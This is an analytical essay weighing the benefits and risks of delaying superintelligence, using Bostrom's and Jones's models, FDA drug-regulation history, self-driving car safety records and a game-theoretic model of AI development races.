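
Very slow safety progress favours launching at once because waiting reduces the risk so little. In the model, immediate launch can therefore be the best choice even at a 50 per cent risk, if that risk would fall by only 1 per cent a year. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, since the safety work is soon done. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate.

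The 0.76 per cent row uses the world's actual death rate. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, out of roughly 8.2 billion people. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 implies over 200 million. That rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. The timing matters more for a decision about the next few years, and correcting it lengthens the best wait from eight months to about a decade. (The table's 11 years is slightly too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.) This correction changes the result more than discounting or risk aversion does, and it requires no change in moral outlook.

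### Discounting, quality and the worst off

Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further away it is. It shrinks the value of gaining many centuries of life but barely reduces the weight of dying soon, so the best wait gets longer. The effect can reverse if life after a successful launch is also much better. With a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the best wait in the 20 per cent case drops from 2.6 years to zero, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. Making life 1,000 times better adds little to this effect, because once the gain is large enough, almost all that matters is the chance of living to receive it.

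Many people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Bostrom models this by having the value of a life rise with its length to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. The smaller gain justifies a longer wait before deployment, though a 14-fold gain is still very large.

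The best time to launch also differs from person to person. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live 10 more years should accept an immediate launch at any risk below about 48 per cent. Someone who expects 60 more would wait four years for the risk to fall from 20 per cent to 13 per cent. Poor or miserable people have less to lose if the launch fails. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually mean launching sooner, since they are more likely to be old, sick or poor.

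Whether the old or the young have the stronger claim depends on what makes someone badly off. If a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, the young do, and they would prefer to wait. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unappealing in old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

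### Reaching capability quickly and then pausing

Bostrom advises building AI quickly and then pausing, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice rests on a guess about when safety work achieves most. Before artificial general intelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that.

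Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready. Safety work then cuts it at a rate of 90 per cent a year for three months, 50 per cent a year for the next year, and 10 per cent a year after that. The risk falls to about 11 per cent after three months and 5.6 per cent after fifteen. The best pause is fifteen months, because waiting longer does more harm than good, even at the world's actual death rate. A pause taken earlier, while safety progress was still slow, would have removed less risk. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

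Bostrom also models safety tests. At the start, the system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. A dangerous system fails a test more often than a safe one, so a single pass at the start would lower that average to about 20 per cent, and a fail would raise it to about 80. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. He adds that testing is of little use unless the people in charge let the results change their decision.

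Like the plan Scott Alexander described to race now and slow down later, this advice works only if the lead lasts. A company whose competitor is a month behind may have no chance to pause for fifteen months. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he notes that present leads last only a few months. A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause, but he thinks that brings other dangers, including secret projects, military exemptions, a build-up of unused computing power that makes later progress more abrupt, and a temporary ban that nobody ever lifts. He gives no probabilities for these dangers, so the calculation doesn't include them.

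### When AI brings wealth and when it brings longer lives

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Consumption here means the goods and services people use. Society should run the AI until

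value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The threshold is 10 ÷ 1 = 10, so AI is worth running until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them when γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio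 falls to 5 and society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the result depends heavily on an invented number.

In his second model, AI carries a single risk at the moment of adoption and can lengthen life. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
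|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth adds little to well-being. On the scale Jones uses, an average American's well-being is 6, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. Since ordinary growth would close part of that gap anyway, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 7 per cent. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because the years it adds and the years lost to extinction are measured in the same units. Halving the death rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

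The prospect of much longer life justifies taking a lot of risk, but the prospect of abundance justifies very little unless people value their hundredth luxury nearly as much as their first. Economic growth is therefore a weaker argument for fast deployment than medicine, though the medical argument needs evidence that AI would cut death rates across the population.

When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption and a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen life, much as *Astronomical Waste* would suggest. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. The two papers disagree because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so refusal deprives all those generations of their extra years. In *Astronomical Waste*, the alternative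 is only a delay, so only the benefits from that period are lost. Jones says it may be best to put off using AI while its risk can still be lowered.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds that option, along with 2 per cent growth when the AI is off. The 2 per cent growth alone makes AI less worth the risk, and in one case cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. Houlden then tries a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, for an AI that would bring 30 per cent growth. In most cases the pause loses around 0.4 per cent of the value of the future, and in the best case it adds 3.27 per cent. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the future gets more weight or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 per cent. In August 2025 Houlden found an error in the code used to calculate the best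 length of pause. With the corrected code, some pause is best in cases the original got wrong.

### Spending money instead of time

Delay is only one way to reduce the risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks what share of national income should be spent on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average person, which is more than annual GDP per head (about $85,000).

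How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during Covid-19 to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent.

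| Input changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Jones also drew all the inputs at random ten million times. The best amount of safety spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money could do almost nothing about it. The weak point is that nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones lets its effectiveness range from useless to almost complete.

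Still, the result is a problem for anyone who uses the value of saved lives to argue for speed. That same value supports spending far more on safety, whether or not anyone slows down and even if future people aren't counted. A company that says it must hurry to save dying patients should be able to say how much it spends on reducing the risk to everyone else.

### Objections to counting only present people

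The mathematician Olle Häggström criticized Bostrom's 2026 paper soon after it appeared. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade others that future people matter enormously. He also calls the paper's caveats a kind of deniability clause, because if anyone complains that the conclusion is reckless, Bostrom can say it is only what follows from one moral view.

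Bostrom answered similar complaints in an online discussion of the paper. He said he doesn't accept the person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics, but thinks it may be part of a better one and is worth studying separately. His earlier papers had studied the opposite view separately. He added that governments behave more as if they care about current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might live. Critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

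Bostrom's defence of the method is reasonable. His presentation is harder to defend, because he says the analysis implies no particular policy and then offers the harbour slogan as its practical conclusion. He also makes the surgery comparison without stating the condition that only people alive now count.

One commenter tested how much that condition matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the 20 per cent case, this lengthens the recommended wait from eight months to nearly eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent. Bostrom's result therefore depends on people giving future generations almost no weight.

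Children complicate the calculation even for someone who counts only people alive today. A grandmother might gain from an early launch but prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, who need the launch sooner, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. His reply covers only family members who already exist, so it leaves out the concerns of a couple who want children in ten years, or of people who simply want humanity to continue.

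Häggström also thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He may be right, though he offers no survey. A defender could say that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström calls it paternalism to impose a 95 per cent chance of death on someone for their own good. He wants consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

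Some other commenters thought that biotechnology might lengthen life without superintelligence, or that freezing bodies or preserving brains might let people wait. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would make a longer delay sensible, but said it had been slow so far and that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen. He had modelled what happens if death rates fall before launch, without estimating how likely that is. If people could expect 80 more years without superintelligence instead of 40, the best wait in the 20 per cent case would rise from eight months to six and a half years. Several commenters also pointed out that death is the worst outcome in the model, but a government or an AI with total power might keep people alive in misery.

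The most awkward objection comes from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which exceeds 40, so the simple calculation favours launching. The result would be the same if the 3 per cent were the richest people on Earth and everybody knew it in advance. Jones acknowledges the same problem in his model, which treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction and the certain death of 10 per cent of the population as equally bad. Whether an average could justify imposing either one is the question in premise 6.

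### Never building AI and waiting a year

Almost nobody who proposes pausing AI for a year or two wants to give it up for ever, but people quote the 97 per cent figure against them, and that figure compares launching with never launching. With a 20 per cent risk and Bostrom's lifespans, launching now gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years, and never launching gives them 40. Each person would therefore lose an average of 1,080 years if superintelligence were never launched, but only about seven and a half if it were delayed by one year, assuming the world's actual death rate and no improvement in safety.

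That is still a large loss, from about 62 million deaths, but a small gain in safety would make up for it.

| Launch risk now | Risk after a year at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 19.5% |
| 5% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | Waiting can't break even |

When the risk is 20 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by slightly more than half a percentage point. If the risk is already below about 0.7 per cent, even eliminating it wouldn't justify the delay, assuming that only present people count and that success would bring 1,400-year lives. Two people who agree on all the ethics can therefore disagree about a pause because one puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at half a per cent.

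The model also assumes that death rates fall on the day of launch. New treatments need trials, factories and clinics, so most people who would die in the first years after a launch would die with or without a delay. Delaying the launch by a year would still delay the treatments by a year, but it would harm people who fall ill later, and some of them might have another treatment by then.

Waiting also carries AI risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of taking the next step in development from the danger of pausing with the models a laboratory already has. Another month of research is worth taking if it reduces the danger of the steps ahead by more than the danger of pausing for that month. The comparison is simplest if the laboratory later follows the same path it would have taken without the pause. In practice, it will probably have more computing power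 by then and may move faster, which would undo some of the safety gained. Limiting its pace after the pause would protect that gain.

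## Checking claims about lives lost to delay: drugs and self-driving cars

Bostrom and Jones had to guess most of the numbers in their calculations. People have also argued that delaying new medicines and self-driving cars kills people, and in those fields researchers could later measure some of what happened. The argument was partly right in both. Slow approval kept useful drugs from American patients, and one company's driverless cars now crash much less often than human drivers do. But at least one of the delayed drugs turned out to be dangerous, and the company with the safest record had expanded slowly.

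### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In the late 1950s, doctors in many countries gave pregnant women a new sedative called thalidomide, and thousands of babies were born with deformed limbs. At the time, companies in the United States had to show that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), blocked the application to sell thalidomide in the United States because she thought the tests were inadequate.

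Some Americans took the drug anyway, because companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reported as pregnant. Women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had ten babies with deformities.

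In 1962 Congress gave the FDA control over human trials, removed the time limit on its decisions, and required companies to prove that new drugs work. The last requirement came from earlier Senate hearings about high prices for drugs of doubtful value, and had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think even the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

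### What the law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effect on consumers in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that companies introduced 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he fitted a model to the years before it, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

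Losing those drugs did harm only if they were worth having. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had misled doctors about new drugs, they would have stopped prescribing them as they gained experience. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 made up 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. He then used prices and sales to estimate how much more the missing drugs would have been worth to buyers than they cost.

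He estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year from reduced innovation and another $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved at most $100–150 million by not buying ineffective drugs, and probably less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year.

Peltzman measured this loss in dollars rather than deaths from delay, and he left safety out of the paper. In a longer study, he compared the harm from occasional drug disasters like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major treatments. According to Seidman, Peltzman thought the safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance. He still suspected that the country should accept more risk of disaster in return for speed.

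The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that innovation had been falling before 1962, and that the number of truly important new drugs had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman's model accounts for the earlier fall. The second point is stronger, though which drugs count as important is a matter of judgment, and Peltzman said an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change.

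Senator Gaylord Nelson raised a more basic objection, that doctors' purchases don't prove a drug's worth. Peltzman had anticipated this and checked expert ratings. On a harsh reading of them, 16 of the 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20 per cent) were ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70 (about 10 per cent). Peltzman did not count this as an improvement because a difference that large had about a 7 per cent chance of arising by luck. That is a reason to doubt the improvement, but it doesn't show that the law failed to screen out bad drugs.

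### The drug lag

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, whose drug rules had been closer to American ones before 1962. The comparison helps check Peltzman's work, because a worldwide shortage of good ideas for new drugs would have affected both countries. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it introduced only about half as many. Wardell also examined individual drugs and concluded that British patients had gained more from getting them early than they had lost through side effects.

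The FDA at first denied that Americans were missing anything valuable. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau, Richard Crout, conceded that some foreign drugs were potential improvements, but said any lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of the legal standards. Those standards did not cause all of the lag. FDA staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had been able to block new heart drugs, and the agency approved none between 1968 and 1972.

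Critics of the FDA pointed to practolol, one of a class of heart drugs called beta-blockers. British doctors could give it to some patients with asthma who could not take the alternative available in the United States. Trials later found that several beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack, so delays in approving them for that use probably did cause deaths. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The caution that delayed useful beta-blockers also protected American patients from these injuries.

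### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications by set deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether the deadlines led to worse decisions. In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, they compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs approved since the law, counting how many in each group had to leave the market or carry the FDA's most serious warning. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results. Serious problems appeared in 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved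 near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5 per cent of 226 others (about 11). At the 5 per cent rate, the first group would have had about four, so the finding depends on roughly nine drugs.

Difficulty alone wouldn't explain a cluster of problems among drugs approved immediately before the deadline. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and also cause more problems later, but a drug that just misses a deadline is presumably at least as difficult as one that just meets it. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in a longer record and suggest that reviewers were hurrying the final discussions about labels and risks.

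In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in that data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, whose reputation was at stake, but correcting the data could well change a result based on so few drugs. The evidence for a deadline effect is suggestive at best.

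Even if the effect is real, faster review may have done more good than harm, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews were worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn at 56,000 years at most. The first figure is an economic value converted into years of life, not a count of patients saved. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the FDA became faster partly by spending more on checking.

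### Why victims of delay are hard to find

Suppose that 10 in every 100 patients with a disease die, and a new drug would reduce that to 8. Delaying the drug kills two of the ten, but nobody can tell which two, even afterwards. Thalidomide's victims were much easier to identify because their deformities were otherwise very rare and their mothers could remember taking the drug.

Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. Seidman describes a bias in Congress towards "specific and visible victims" over those who cannot be identified.

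A bad drug can have invisible victims too, if it causes a common illness. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Most people who have a heart attack while taking such a drug never learn whether it was the cause. Supporters of speed are right that we should count the victims we can't see, but we have to include people harmed by bad drugs as well as people harmed by delay.

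### Musk's claim about Autopilot

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla hit a lorry while driving on Autopilot. The system steers and brakes but needs a person to supervise it. That July Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that Autopilot, when used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone. He said it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay its release merely for fear of bad press or legal liability. Tesla said drivers had covered 130 million miles on Autopilot with one known death, compared with one death every 94 million miles for all American vehicles.

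One death is far too little evidence for that comparison. By the usual statistical standard, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. The baseline was also wrong, because Tesla's cars were new and people used Autopilot mostly on motorways, while the national figure includes old cars, motorcycles and country roads. Musk's moral claim would be reasonable if Autopilot were much safer, but nobody could have known that in 2016.

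### The RAND model

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made a more careful case for early release in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve.

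Releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives over 30 years in every combination tested, and over 15 years in nearly all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports a difference of thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

These savings depend heavily on the cars improving sooner because people are using them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 36,560 American road deaths in 2018. If self-driving cars did a tenth of all driving, cars that were 10 per cent safer would prevent about 370 deaths a year, and cars that were 90 per cent safer would prevent about 3,300. A year with the safer cars would therefore prevent about as many deaths as nine years with the less safe ones. Early release saves many lives if it brings the safer cars forward, but an early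 accident that delays them by a year can cancel nine years of gains from the less safe ones.

### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms, and switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

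Uber relied on a human operator to step in, but the operator was looking at a phone. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, its weak supervision of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Most of these faults would have been cheap to fix and had little to do with the limits of the technology, so Uber could have learned about them without putting Herzberg at risk. Uber stopped testing for months and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

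General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when a human driver hit a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise denied withholding video of the dragging, but it took all its driverless cars off American roads within days and later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

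### Waymo's record

Waymo has the strongest evidence that driverless cars reduce injuries. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, studied 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They compared eleven types of crash with human crash records. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Driverless Cars Are Better Than Humans At Avoiding Crashes* reports that the study found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

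Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026). People often don't report minor crashes to the police, but companies must report them to the federal government. The researchers therefore read the company reports and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years.

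At the human crash rate, those miles would have produced about 203 crashes. Even if the researchers had missed half of Waymo's crashes, the true total would have been 128, still 37 per cent lower. But Waymo and human drivers were not driving in quite the same conditions. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, against 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars also carried no passengers for nearly half of their miles, so there were fewer people to hurt. In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was only 35 per cent lower, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

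Insurance claims give similar results without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was 90 per cent compared with people driving new cars that had modern safety features.

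Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. The company says its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Deaths are harder to compare because, at the national rate, human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over that distance.

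These figures support RAND's warning against waiting for perfection. A rule requiring 90 per cent fewer injury crashes would still keep Waymo's cars off the road. But Waymo did not release its cars as early as it could have. It spent years testing with people at the wheel, then expanded from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024. Three companies are too few to prove that Waymo did better because it was patient, since it may have had better engineers. Still, its record is better evidence for gradual release than for releasing as fast as possible.

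### When early release can save lives, and which AI uses qualify

Early release is easiest to defend when harm comes in small, separate events. Waymo's cars could crash 64 times and the company could learn from each crash, and no single crash could kill thousands of people. But the risks can stop being small and separate without anyone noticing, because a bad software update could affect every car at once.

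Checking these claims also requires a known baseline. Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles would mean little without the human figure of 4.06. Musk's claim failed largely because he used the wrong comparison.

The company must be able to withdraw the product before the harm grows. Cruise did this within days. Withdrawing thalidomide worked much less well, because the injuries appeared months after women took the drug, and by then it had been on sale in West Germany for four years. A product whose harm is slow or hidden may injure many people before anyone knows to withdraw it.

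A regulator needs data that the company doesn't control. American companies must report their automated cars' crashes but not their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They also had to sort the reports by hand, which they say won't be practical as fleets grow.

| AI use | Small, separate harms | Known baseline | Can be withdrawn | Regulator has data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
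| Driverless taxis | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Crashes, but not always mileage |
| Reading medical scans | Mostly | Yes, doctors' error rates | Yes | Some |
| Chatbots giving health or emotional advice | Mostly, but often hidden | Poor | Yes, if the company runs the model | Little |
| Agents that find and exploit software flaws | No, one flaw can affect many systems | Poor | Only if nobody has copied the model | Little |
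| Help with making biological weapons | No | None that helps | Too late after one attack | Little |
| Automating AI research inside a company | No | None | Only while people keep control | Very little |

AI that reads medical scans comes closest to meeting the conditions that made Waymo's record possible. A hospital can run the AI alongside its doctors, compare their mistakes, and switch it off. Delaying such a system may lead to deaths, and it is possible to estimate how many. A model with published weights doesn't meet the condition that it can be switched off, whatever people use it for, because its developer has no control over other people's copies.

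The uses in the bottom rows can't build up a safety record in the same way. A system with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year will get through ten years without one about 90 per cent of the time, and a system with a 0.1 per cent chance will do so 99 per cent of the time. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore barely help to tell the two systems apart, even though one is ten times as dangerous. Researchers can learn something from near misses and controlled tests, but a developer who releases such a system early can't expect ordinary use to reveal the risk without intolerable harm.

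## Calculating how competition changes the risk

When people can't safely discover a danger through ordinary use, the public depends on the precautions a company takes beforehand, and competition may lead companies to take fewer. If it does, any assessment of premise 5 (the gains from going fast outweigh the added risk) has to include the risk created when rivals drop precautions to keep up. Researchers have modelled this effect since 2013. The evidence from AI companies is newer, and most of it shows that precautions failed but not why.

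### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) uses five variables to model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which the model draws at random, with every value from 0 to *µ* equally likely.
- *µ* is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
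- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who builds the AI) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the losers' precautions don't affect that risk. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

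In one example, two teams compete with *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers in 2013 were in nearly this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.) Both teams choose the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 0.1 ÷ *µ*, or five percentage points, a gain of 0.05. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a loss of 0.05. The gain and loss cancel, so both teams keep full safety and the risk is zero. The general rule for the safety level is *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

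If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses *s* = *c* ÷ (*e* × (*n* − 1) + 1), again with a maximum of 1. In the example, this is half its capability. A weak team takes fewer precautions because it rarely wins, and its precautions matter only if it does. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

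If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. When *e* is 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead can have a safety level of at most 0.3 and still win. If it took any more care, its rival would overtake it by dropping nearly all precautions, because the rival gains nothing from losing, even to a safe winner. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is 5/12, or 42 per cent.

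| What the teams know | Risk with capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Risk with capabilities 1.5 and 0.2 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0 | 42% |

Knowing a rival's progress makes a close race much more dangerous but a one-sided race safe. Average risk rises because most races in the example are fairly close. In three-quarters of them, the lead is less than 1, which is too small for the leader to take full safety precautions and still stay ahead.

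The next table changes the inputs.

| Input changed | Teams know nothing | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity is 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* is 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* and enmity are both 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, because a team that would gain something from a rival's success has less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it. This matters for premise 4 (the rival's success would be worse), because in this model a developer who becomes convinced that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe will take fewer precautions, even if nothing about the technology or the rival has changed.

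Extra teams usually increase the risk. When nobody knows any capabilities, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting its precautions. But extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to cut its precautions. In the bottom row of the table, unusually, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private.

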